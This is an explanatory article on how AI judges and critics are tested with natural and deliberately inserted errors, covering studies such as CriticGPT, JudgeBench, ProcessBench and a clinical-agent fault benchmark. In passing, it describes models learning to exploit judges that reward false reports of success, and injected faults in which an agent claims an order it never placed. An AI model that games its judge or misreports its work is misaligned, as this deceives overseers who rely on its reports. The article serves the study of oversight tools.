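# Natural and inserted errors in tests of AI judges and critics

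## What these tests measure and where their errors come from

Judges and critics are language models that check the work of other language models. A *judge* scores a response, picks the better of two, or labels a response correct or incorrect. A *critic* writes out what is wrong with a response. Both exist mostly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) gives this expense as the reason developers adopted judges. Developers now use judges for more than ranking models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following an earlier survey, lists three uses: measuring how well a model performs, improving a model in training, and building datasets.

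A bad judge can do lasting harm in training. In reinforcement learning, a judge may score a model's responses, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* that a judge that takes claims at face value may reward a convincing but false report of success, and that the model can learn to exploit this.

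Critics usually work alongside people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer handled more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed code changes) a day.

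AI judges assess so much work that they need testing themselves. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that we can't assume judges are reliable. One easy test is to check whether a judge agrees with a second, larger judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, explain that this proves little, because two judges that look only at the final answer to a maths problem will agree even though neither has checked the working.

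So they made errors of their own. They took 720 model-written solutions with correct final answers, changed one number in the middle of the working, and left the answer alone. Three judges had accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the untouched solutions. They accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. Without the altered copies, those approval rates would have looked perfectly healthy. (A lenient human marker might also forgive one odd digit in a long solution as a slip of the pen, so the result does not settle how these judges treat a mistake in reasoning that a model makes by itself.)

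### The terms

These tests need both responses known to be wrong and correct ones. The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of responses with a known error in which the judge or critic finds that error. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct responses that the judge or critic calls wrong. Both rates are needed because a judge that rejects everything scores 100% on each. Sanayei and colleagues therefore subtract the false alarm rate from the detection rate. They tested their verifier on 637 pairs of AI agent runs, each with one run containing a deliberate fault and one clean run. It detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs.

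False alarms cost something in use, too. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of a reviewer's comment as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where each C is a cost. Take a real bug that would waste an hour, a comment that takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm that does ten minutes' worth of further damage. A comment with a one-in-five chance of being right then loses a minute on average (12 − 5 − 8). A critic can also find the real error and invent two more in the same response, and the false alarm rate, which counts only correct responses, misses this.

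The errors in these tests are either *natural errors*, which a model made while trying to answer correctly, or *inserted errors*, which a person, a model or a program put into a response on purpose. Researchers also call inserted errors planted, injected or synthetic. For both kinds, the tester needs a *reference error*, a written description of the known error, to compare with what the judge or critic reports.

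In an early study, Saunders and colleagues worried that people who saw many machine-written critiques might simply be accepting bad ones. A raw count of critiques could not distinguish this from real help. So they asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries and record the "intended" critique of each, which let them count how often readers found a known flaw. Readers found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without.

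### One function, two errors

Here is a small programming task: write a Python function that opens a file, but refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. GPT-4 got it wrong, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) prints its answer. In shortened form:

```python
def get_file_object(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError
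    return open(full, "r")
```

The third line compares letters when it should compare folders. A file in `/safedir_old` passes the check because that folder's name also begins with `/safedir`. This is a natural error, and it is easy to make because the line reads almost like the English instruction.

The next version is an invention for illustration. It starts from a sound function, which first works out where the path really leads and then compares whole folder names. Somebody has since changed one word:

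```python
def get_file_object(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([path, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
        raise FileAccessError
    return open(full, "r")
```

Inside the square brackets, `path` used to be `full`, so the check now tests the raw text the user typed. In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes the check and the function opens a system file.

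The tester knows where the error is in the edited function, because it is the word that changed, but somebody had to find the error in GPT-4's function. Some natural errors are not in any particular line. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes a task about nested pairs of square brackets that all six models tested treated as the textbook exercise of checking whether brackets balance. Every line of such an answer may be correct for the balancing exercise, and the error is that the model misread the task.

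Severity differs in the same way. Whoever edited the second function could choose how much damage it would do, and chose a serious error that lets a user reach any file the program can read. How much GPT-4's mistake matters depends on whether the machine has a neighbouring folder whose name happens to trigger the bug. A tester has to guess how severe the mistake is, or ask several people and average their answers.

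GPT-4's function has at least one other error, because `abspath` does not follow symbolic links (files that point to other files), so a link inside `/safedir` can lead out of it. OpenAI's critic mentioned both errors in a single comment. It also complained that the function opens files only for reading. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) concede that the critic overstates the severity of its other complaints about this function. A tester who has only one reference error has no ready way to score the other problems a critic reports.

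Errors often occur together. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 faulty programs into ten kinds of bug and gave about 38% of them more than one label. That slightly overstates the number of separate bugs, since one bug can fit two kinds, and the three models that wrote the programs are old. But newer models still make mistakes. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models, and describes mistakes ranging from calling a function before declaring it to missing an edge case.

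Inserting errors doesn't fully avoid this problem either. The one-word edit above has a side effect that its author may not have intended. `commonpath` raises an error when given both absolute and relative paths, so a plain `notes.txt` now crashes the function. A tester who edits a model's answer may also start from one that already contains errors, so the "correct" version can still have mistakes that checking missed.

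### What each source buys

When testers insert an error, they know where it is and have a matched correct version for comparison. If a judge accepts the correct function and rejects the edited one, only the edit or chance variation in the judge's output can explain the difference. Taşaltı and colleagues make five copies of every solution, one untouched and four damaged in different ways, to see which kind of damage affects a judge. Natural errors rarely come with a matched correct version. The right and wrong answers in a natural set tend to differ in their questions, length and difficulty, and a judge could be reacting to any of those.

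The advantage of natural errors is that they are the ones a judge will meet in use. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) take the strict view that artificial mistakes cannot test error detection in realistic settings. They built their benchmark from 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, on tasks that are difficult for a model but that a person can still mark objectively. Fourteen expert annotators spent 90 hours marking the responses.

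A fair reply to the strict view is that natural sets don't quite represent the mistakes that occur in use either, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and so lean towards noticeable ones. Trębacz and colleagues admit a related limit in a test of their reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed. If the reviewer reports something new, the test cannot show whether it is right. Some researchers hedge by using both natural and inserted errors. Sanayei and colleagues ran their verifier on deliberate faults and on TRAIL, a collection of 148 recorded agent runs in which annotators had marked 841 real errors.

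### The CriticGPT study

The study by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI is still the most useful for comparing natural and inserted errors, because it tested the same critics on both. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. This stops working once raters can no longer see what is wrong with a response, so the team trained a critic, CriticGPT, to help raters by pointing out problems in code.

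The two test sets, *Human Inserted Bugs* and *Human Detected Bugs*, come from the same stream of questions and ChatGPT answers, limited to answers in which at least half the lines are Python. For *Human Inserted Bugs*, OpenAI paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into the answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. For *Human Detected Bugs*, OpenAI collected answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem and given a low score. The contractors' and raters' descriptions serve as the reference errors for their respective sets.

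The team describes the detected bugs as more natural than the inserted ones but easier for people to spot, because a person had already caught each of them once. It describes the inserted bugs as more severe on average.

Two of its measures matter most for the comparison. *Critique-bug inclusion* measures whether a critique names the reference error. A contractor reads the critique beside a description of the bug and rates inclusion from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"). *Comprehensiveness* measures whether the critique covers all clear and severe problems, including any that nobody had recorded beforehand. A critique that names the reference error but misses a worse bug scores well on inclusion and badly on comprehensiveness. Both measures behave like a detection rate, and a critic can raise both by listing more problems, so the contractors also marked invented problems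 and nitpicks.

For most of the project, the team used inclusion on the inserted bugs to guide its work. When it checked how well this carried over to the detected bugs, it measured comprehensiveness instead. Any gap between the two sets may therefore be partly due to the difference in measures.

The study is also old for this field. Its critics belong to the GPT-4 generation, and Trębacz and colleagues, writing at OpenAI a year and a half later, say that the CriticGPT work addressed simpler tasks and did not suit deployment. The study's design remains much more useful than its percentages, which are weak evidence of how well a critic in use in late 2026 would perform.

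Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because they read unnaturally. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) raises this concern about its own benchmark, which tests AI reviewers on scientific papers into which a language model has written contradictions. The paper argues that odd wording should make the test easier, so it can't explain low scores. But this argument doesn't cover high scores, which could mean either that the reviewer understands the paper or that it notices clumsy sentences. For each conclusion about a judge or critic, we therefore need to ask whether it would still hold if inserted errors were replaced with natural ones, or the reverse.

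## Collecting errors that models made themselves

To build a set of natural errors, a tester chooses tasks, has a model attempt them, picks out the wrong responses, finds where each one goes wrong, and asks somebody else to confirm the finding. Picking out the wrong responses is the difficult part. A tester can check them against an answer key, pay experts to read them, or collect complaints from people who were already rating responses. Each method misses certain errors, so the choice of method can change how hard the test is, even when the same model made the mistakes.

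The choice of tasks limits which errors a benchmark can collect. For ReaLMistake, Kamoi and colleagues ruled out school arithmetic as too easy for the models, and specialist questions and very long documents as too hard for the annotators. They chose three tasks: writing a maths word problem to a list of requirements, checking every part of a claim against evidence, and answering factual questions, some of which contain a false assumption. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses and Llama 2 70B in about 80%.

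GPT-4 created the false assumptions by changing numbers and words in real questions. The questions therefore contain inserted errors, but the judge has to find the natural error that a model makes when it answers such a question without noticing the false assumption.

### Marking against an answer key

The easiest method is to use questions with known answers or, for programs, a test suite. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems. They sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, marked them automatically, and kept only the questions with both right and wrong responses. Each pair has a right and a wrong response to the same question, and the judge has to pick the right one. They showed the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory choices as a failure. Because one model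 wrote both responses, preferring a particular model's style does little to help a judge.

This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. No people annotated them, so nearly all of the cost is computing time, and the closest equivalent to annotator agreement is agreement between two automatic markers. The original marker sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting, so the team had GPT-4o-mini mark every response again and dropped any on which the two markers disagreed.

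The method finds wrong answers without finding the error in them. A judge can do well by solving the question itself and choosing the response with the matching answer, without following either argument. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it only had to state a preference, and 56.6% with a prompt to write its own answer first and then analyse both responses. When it simply solved the questions it got 54.6%. JudgeBench therefore seems to measure mostly whether a judge can answer the question. (Coding is an exception. GPT-4o solved 74% of those problems but picked the right program only 60% of the time.)

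Marking against an answer key also passes any response that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured how often this happens in maths. They collected step-by-step solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones, and paid people with doctoral-level training to find the first wrong step in each. One problem is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°. Its third step then changes cos 208° to cos 28° by using the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two have opposite signs. The annotators marked only the first wrong step because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong number, and people disagree about whether to call those steps wrong.

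The finished set has 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing collections, which run from school arithmetic to olympiad maths:

| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step | First three annotators agreed (flawed solutions) | First three annotators agreed (error-free solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
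| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Of the 1,700 solutions with right answers, 521 contain a wrong step. If a tester used the answer key to label all of these as correct, a perfect judge of reasoning would appear to have a false alarm rate of 31% overall and 52% on the Omni-MATH problems. An answer key is good enough for testing whether a judge can identify wrong answers, but it is a poor basis for testing whether a judge can follow an argument. It is useless for proofs, which have no final answer to check.

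### Paying experts to read the responses

Someone has to read a solution to find the wrong step, and annotators don't always agree on where it is. Three experts annotated each ProcessBench solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same result. They discarded the solutions that never reached that point, which were about 30% of the total. The annotators had passed an exam for the job, and the team gave them reference solutions after they reported hesitating over problems they weren't sure how to solve. Even so, on the Omni-MATH problems, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the flawed solutions that stayed in the set.

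Experts can agree on the errors that remain. The discarded ones probably include many of the subtle or debatable mistakes that a judge would also find hardest, so a detection rate measured on the remaining errors is likely to be too high.

ReaLMistake had much less disagreement. One annotator marked each response and another checked the marking, at about six minutes a response, and the team removed only 3.8% of cases as ambiguous or outside its criteria. As a check, experts marked 210 of the responses afresh and averaged 95.7 out of 100 on F1, though they missed 18% of the errors in GPT-4's word problems. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged responses that are wrong. The agreement comes largely from the choice of tasks, which use short texts and school-level maths, so we can't learn much from this set about errors that take an expert half an hour to find.

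The models of the time did badly on these errors, even though people found them clear. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 detected 7% of the errors in its own fact checks, though everything it flagged was a real error. Claude 3 Opus detected 39%. Listing "error" before "no error" among the possible answers in the prompt raised the average detection rate across twelve models by 16 or 27 percentage points, depending on the wording, but made little difference to the strongest models.

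### Using complaints from raters

OpenAI found the errors in *Human Detected Bugs* at little cost, because it was already paying people to rate ChatGPT's answers. Contractors it paid to review code from scratch took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues don't say how large the set is and have not released it, so outsiders can't check what kinds of bug it contains.

A set like this contains only the errors that a rater noticed. In another experiment, OpenAI ran its critic over ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Many errors still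 seem to go unreported, although the two figures come from different selections of answers and some reviewers may have believed a mistaken critique.

OpenAI also kept only complaints with a good written description, because contractors comparing two critiques of ordinary low-rated code often disagreed about which was better. They agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. But the rule excludes errors that a rater sensed but couldn't explain, and a critic may be most useful for those.

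### Keeping only the hard cases

A natural set can be too easy, so testers often filter it for difficulty. The JudgeBench rule, which keeps a question only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong, is a filter of this kind. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that k responses include both a right and a wrong one is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With five responses, the chance that a question is included is 94% if the model gets it right half the time, 23% if it gets it right 95% of the time, and zero if it always gets it wrong. The rule therefore selects for questions the model answers inconsistently and excludes its most consistent mistakes. The bracket task from Sharifloo and colleagues, which all six models misread in the same way, would probably never get into such a set.

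The filter also builds in one particular model's weaknesses. Tan and colleagues checked this by making 270 new pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o. On GPT-4o's pairs, Claude had been the better judge, by 64.3% to 56.6%. On Claude's pairs it scored 44.8% and GPT-4o scored 53.9%, so the two judges changed places. GPT-4o's small drop suggests that Claude's pairs are a little harder for everyone, but that can't account for Claude losing almost 20 points. (Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance, which makes 44.8% look worse than guessing. In fact a judge that tossed a fresh coin for each order would contradict itself half the time and score 25%.)

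This makes it risky to rank judges on errors made by one of them. But a developer whose model checks its own work should want to test it on errors it made.

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment with natural errors on much harder problems. They wanted pairs of programs, one passing its tests and one failing, that people would struggle to tell apart. That required difficult competition problems, which GPT-4 rarely solved, so they had to sample many attempts to get a passing program. Contractors saw one critique of each program and had 20 minutes to say which program was correct, without running either.

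The critiques gave no significant help. The team suspects this is because it had spent far more computing on finding the programs than on criticising them. It also used an early critic, without the search procedure that improved the final CriticGPT, and it didn't study what happens when a critic gets much more computing time. The result is therefore weak evidence about what critics can do in principle. But the same team found that critics helped people considerably on bugs from everyday ChatGPT use, so a good result on one set of natural errors may not hold for another.

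### A collection with both kinds

Some collections mix natural errors with deliberate ones under a single name. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, published five datasets for testing whether models can find flaws in long answers. A tester who wants natural errors has to choose among them:

| Dataset | Where the errors come from | How people located them |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (319 medical questions) | Natural: GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians criticised each answer |
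| CELS (452 arguments on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | Mixed: a model argued for an answer it had been given, right or wrong | Two or three specialists checked every sentence |
| Modified TheoremQA (95 maths and science solutions) | Inserted: GPT-4 altered expert solutions | GPT-4 named the altered step and the researchers checked it |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (191 graduate-level science questions) | Deliberate: GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions and experts revised most of them | The first wrong step has a recorded number |
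| Python650 (648 programs) | Inserted: GPT-4 put a bug into about half of them | Annotators wrote a test that the program fails, without marking the bug |

The errors in CELS are hard to classify as natural or inserted. Each model wrote one argument for each side of every question, so half of the arguments defend a wrong answer. Nobody told the models which mistakes to make, but they weren't trying to answer correctly either. Mistakes in the arguments for the right answer are closer to natural ones, so a tester could analyse the two halves separately.

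Python650 also includes written arguments about whether each program works. The team kept buggy programs that GPT-4 had wrongly approved, so GPT-4's explanations of why they work are natural errors, even though the bugs themselves were inserted. For some correct programs, however, the team could get an opposing argument only by asking GPT-4 to imagine a manipulative programmer who invents a bug.

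The natural errors were much harder to identify. When another clinician described what was wrong with the Adversarial MedQA answers, the description matched the reference error in only 34% of cases. A model that could see both the correct and the altered solution identified the recorded error 93% of the time in Modified TheoremQA and 74% of the time in GPQA Diamond Plus. The comparison isn't fair, because the clinician had no correct solution to work from and medical answers can be wrong in several ways at once. Still, given the clinician's 34%, a critic that scores 40% on Adversarial MedQA could be doing about as well as a doctor.

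### How natural sets age

The natural errors in a collection depend on which models made them. ReaLMistake consists of mistakes by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by Llama 2, and the solutions in ProcessBench come from open models from 2024 or earlier. A leading model of late 2026 is unlikely to make the cosine mistake described above, and a judge that catches that mistake may still miss the errors the newer model makes.

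In 2024, strong models barely beat guessing on JudgeBench's pairs, and GPT-4o's score of 56.6% was typical. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 80.9% and judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

But higher scores on an old set don't show that judges are keeping up with the models they check. A 2026 judge checking GPT-4o's errors is much stronger than the model that made them. In practice, it will often check models as strong as itself, and Claude's 20-point drop on its own pairs suggests that this is much harder. A new judge's score on pairs made from its own responses is more useful to anyone deploying it.

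Recent judges also still disagree about correctness. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, compared 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of responses. Where two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which one had the more correct final answer only 66% of the time. (Most of the 17 collections behind those pairs record preferences and not errors, so this figure is no substitute for a detection rate.)

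Old test sets can also leak into training data. Tan and colleagues note that the best reward models (models that score responses during training) reached 97% on an earlier pair of maths and coding tests. They suspect that the models had trained on some of the public data used in those tests.

Mistakes in the answer key cause more trouble as models improve. In Adversarial MedQA, neither clinician chose the key's answer for 97 of the 319 questions, and Recchia and colleagues set those aside as unreliable. They had picked questions on which GPT-4 disagreed with the key, which makes it more likely that the key itself is wrong. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions has 20 wrong answers in its key. A model that is right 80% of the time will disagree with the key about 216 times, and in 16 of those cases the model is right. A model that is right 98% of the time will disagree about 40 times, and about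 half of those "errors" will be correct answers. A tester who reruns an old procedure with a stronger model can therefore penalise judges for accepting correct answers.

Sets built from answer keys are at least easy to renew, because a tester can run the same procedure on a newer model and fresh questions. LiveBench, one of the sources for JudgeBench, publishes new questions every month. Expert annotation takes far longer to repeat. The clinicians in Adversarial MedQA spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, or roughly 300 hours for two clinicians and 319 questions. Recordings of AI agents need even more reading. TRAIL, the collection of agent runs on which Sanayei and colleagues tested their verifier, has nearly six marked errors per run, and annotators have to decide whether a late error is a new mistake or a consequence of an earlier one.

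## Inserting errors and verifying them

A tester who inserts an error doesn't have to find one, but must then check that the response is now wrong. An edit can change nothing, change something harmless, or break more than the tester intended. Some methods need hardly any judgement because a program makes every edit. Others rely on a model or a skilled person to produce a plausible mistake. Methods that need more judgement can produce subtler errors, but those errors are harder to check.

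### Edits made by a program

A program can insert errors by applying a fixed rule, such as changing a number or flipping a condition. Take this line:

```python
if age >= 18: admit(visitor)
```

A program can insert errors into code by applying simple rules. For example, a rule that reverses comparisons changes `>=` to `<`, so an age check meant to admit adults admits only children. A tester can make thousands of such errors with little effort, and each comes with a reference error because the inserting program records what it changed. Software engineers have used this method, called *mutation testing*, since the 1970s to check whether a set of tests detects errors in code.

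Rules change code without regard to its meaning, so some changes don't introduce an error. For example, replacing `count > 0` with `count != 0` doesn't affect the program's behaviour, because a count is never negative.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used rules to test judges of AI agents that work in hospital records. The agents looked up results and placed orders in MedAgentBench, a simulated record system. Ghafouri kept 193 runs that passed both the benchmark's own marker and a stricter rule-based checker, then made 416 copies, each with one fault.

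In one type of fault, the program multiplies a potassium dose by ten. If the final answer mentions the dose, the program changes it there too, so that the run doesn't contradict itself. If the fault is a lookup for the wrong patient, the program sends the altered request to a fresh server and puts the real reply into the run. Six judges then read the complete runs:

| Fault | Edit | Faulty runs | Share that most judges flagged |
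|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A lookup or order uses another patient's number | 60 | 100% |
| Wrong dose | Dose multiplied or divided by ten | 18 | 100% |
| Wrong unit | The number stays and the unit changes | 60 | 100% |
| Wrong code | A valid code for a different test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% |
| Skipped check | The lookup of a lab result disappears and the order stays | 38 | 95% |
| False completion | The order disappears and the answer still reports it | 60 | 90% |
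| Ignored result | An order goes against the lab result, or a needed order is missing | 60 | 85% |
| Misreported value | The agent cites a value that contradicts the record | 60 | 35% |

On average, a judge flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 6% of the correct ones. The low figure for misreported values may partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as unsafe. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had noticed the contradiction and still passed the run.

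A tester also has to make sure that the judge can see the fault. In about three-quarters of the faulty runs, the final answer was the same as in the correct run, so a judge that read only the final answer saw the same text in both versions. When shown only final answers, the judges flagged 56% of correct runs and were no more likely to flag a faulty run with an unchanged answer than its correct original. A tester who looked only at the faulty runs might have reported a detection rate of around half for errors that no judge could have seen.

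The inserted faults also differ from the agents' own mistakes. To insert a skipped check, the program deletes the lookup and leaves the order that depended on it. Ghafouri found nine unaltered runs in which an agent had skipped a check and the benchmark's marker had missed it. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but hadn't looked at the result that would justify this. We can infer little from the 95% in the table about whether judges would notice a skipped check when no order was placed.

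The medication errors raise a similar doubt. Agents rarely completed those tasks, so a script produced 32 of the 34 correct runs with a medication order. The dose errors therefore mostly test judges on edits to runs that no model produced.

Ghafouri reports that the rule-based checker and a majority vote of the judges together caught 97% of the faults. The checker caught every fault in five of the eight types, largely because Ghafouri had also written rules for those faults. It would probably do worse on faults that nobody had thought to list.

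### A model that edits from a list

A rule can multiply a dose, but it can't easily produce a believable wrong diagnosis. For that, testers can give a model a good answer and a list of error types, and ask it to edit one of those errors into the answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 types of medical error, which were drawn from earlier research and revised with a panel of clinicians. One is the threshold error, where the advice is right but the number that triggers it is wrong. For example, advice to keep blood pressure below 130/80 is changed to below 135/85.

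Not every error type suits every answer. For example, an answer that mentions no drug can't contain a dosage error. Two models therefore separately select the types that apply, and the team uses only those that both select. An editing model then inserts the error and lists its changes. A program checks that those changes account for the new text, and a judge checks that the intended error is there, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and leaves the answer fluent. If the edit fails, the editing model gets the feedback and one more attempt. After a second failure, the team discards the edit.

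Farrow and colleagues used these pairs to test grading by rubric, in which a judge marks an answer against a list of criteria for that question. On all three medical benchmarks they tried, the most common result was a tie between the original and altered answers. They measured how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. The best result was 0.60, on HealthBench. A result of 0.5 would mean that the altered answer scored higher as often as the original did. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often. If a criterion requires only that the answer recommend a blood pressure target, 135/85 satisfies it as well as 130/80.

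The editing model never saw the rubrics. Farrow and colleagues describe an earlier test in which other researchers instead told the model to contradict the rubric. That instruction should make a rubric look better, because every error then involves something the rubric covers.

These edits may not all be errors that matter. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, read 117 of the pairs, two reviewers to a pair. In 80% of the reviews, they said the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned four types of error, including overconfidence and sending a patient to hospital unnecessarily, which may do harm without changing the main treatment. A judge that passes one of these may be making the same decision a doctor would.

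### A model that writes the wrong answer

Instead of editing a correct answer, some testers ask a model to write a fluent wrong one. Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1973 to carry cars. The model might write that engineers built the bridge for trains and converted it later. The error is in the whole idea rather than a single word. But the right and wrong answers may also differ in length and tone, and the wrong one may contain several errors, so the tester loses the close match that makes editing useful.

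The tester also loses an easy way to check that the model did what it was told. Ballı (2026) describes a case where this caused a serious problem in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, which compared three judges in English and Turkish. The English items came from HaluEval, a public benchmark that supplies a right answer and a made-up one for each question. For the Turkish items, a DeepSeek model read the start of an encyclopedia article and wrote one answer that was faithful to it and one that contradicted it. One judge, GLM, scored 96% in English and 64% in Turkish.

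This 32-point gap looked reliable. It appeared with 50 Turkish items and again with 500. The three judges' scores were in the same order as their general ability in Turkish. When a Gemini model wrote the Turkish answers instead, GLM scored 100%, so GLM seemed to have a particular problem with DeepSeek's errors. Ballı developed an explanation based on the languages in GLM's training data.

Then Ballı read about twenty of the DeepSeek answers and found that none was usable. The code that collected the judges' verdicts also collected DeepSeek's answers, and it limited both to 5 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut the wrong answers off after a couple of words. Gemini's answers were complete because they came through separate code without this limit. Of all the DeepSeek answers, 81% were polite openings such as "Tabii ki, iş…" ("Of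 course, here…", cut off mid-word). Another 12% repeated the correct answer exactly, so the judge had nothing to choose between. The rest were other fragments.

With a limit of 300 tokens, almost 99% of the answers were valid. GLM's score on DeepSeek's items, which had been 61% in a set of 200, rose to 100%. The corrected run had only 80 items, but that was enough to show that the large gap had disappeared.

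More items hadn't helped because they all came from the same broken process, so the larger sample only measured the fault more precisely. (The paper is also loose about its main measure. It calls the 64% an accuracy, but its methods section defines the measure as how often a judge makes the same choice when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2.)

This single-author preprint covers one piece of software, so it can't show how common such faults are. Ballı also goes too far in claiming that only reading the answers could have exposed this one. Before reading them, Ballı had found that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, and had treated the short answers as a reason GLM struggled. A simple warning about unusually short answers would have caught the fault on the first day.

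### People who insert errors

A person who understands the task can choose an error that depends on what the response is for. In the earlier file-opening example, changing `full` to `path` is such an error, because only somebody who knows how people abuse file paths would see why it matters.

McAleese and colleagues call this tampering. They chose it partly because contractors who have no known bug to look for can struggle to check obscure claims and to notice important problems that a critique missed. Many ordinary answers also have no serious problems. Starting from ChatGPT's answers kept the code close to what the model writes, which an existing collection of bugs would not have done.

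The contractors could run a model critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. If a contractor removed the folder check from the file-opening function, the critic would probably catch the bug all three times. The contractor would then have to try something less obvious, such as the change from `full` to `path`, which the critic might miss once.

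The rule is quite lenient. If the critic catches a bug with probability d on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least once in three is

1 − d³.

A bug that the critic catches half the time passes the check 88% of the time. A bug that it catches nine times out of ten still passes 27% of the time, and a contractor can raise that to 61% by repeating the whole check up to two more times. OpenAI also didn't strictly enforce the rule. Still, the team reports that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably more subtle and harder for both the researchers and the critics to find, though it doesn't quantify the effect.

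OpenAI replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project. Much of the training data had to contain bugs that ChatGPT missed, and much had to contain bugs that an early CriticGPT missed. This requirement selects for the weaknesses of the critic in use at the time, just as JudgeBench's pairs select for the weaknesses of the model that wrote them. A test set made this way will tend to understate that critic's detection rate relative to others, so it could bias a comparison between ChatGPT and CriticGPT, depending on how many of the bugs had to go undetected by each.

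The contractors who inserted the bugs also rated critiques of them, ranking three model critiques alongside their own description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own descriptions more generously than an independent rater did. When the team later compared critiques by people and models, it made sure that nobody rated their own.

### Checking that the error is an error

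For every inserted error, a tester needs to check that the text changed, that the response is now wrong, that it has no other errors, and that the description of the error is right.

A program can check the first by comparing the two texts. Ballı showed this with 50 Turkish sentences, changing the first number in 30 and deliberately leaving the other 20 unchanged to imitate the kind of fault that had ruined the earlier set. The comparison sorted all 50 correctly at no cost.

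But a comparison can show only that something changed. In Ballı's original set, it would have caught the 12% of wrong answers that copied the right one and passed all the broken openings. For text that a model writes freely, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. If a share p of the items are faulty, the number a tester must read to see at least one with confidence C is

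n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item, a reader has to check 13 randomly chosen items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 228 if 2% are. Reading 20 items is a good way to discover that a process often produces faulty items, but it will probably miss faults that are rare.

A tester can check that a code response is now wrong by running a test suite. In medicine, somebody has to read the answer, which is why the clinicians' 80% in the study by Farrow and colleagues is useful. The original response also needs to be right. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers in that study, and nobody confirmed that they were free of errors. A separate fact-checker that searches for evidence found unsupported claims in 55% of the originals it examined. Some of those flags are probably mistakes by the fact-checker, but some may be real errors in the answers used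 as the correct half of each pair.

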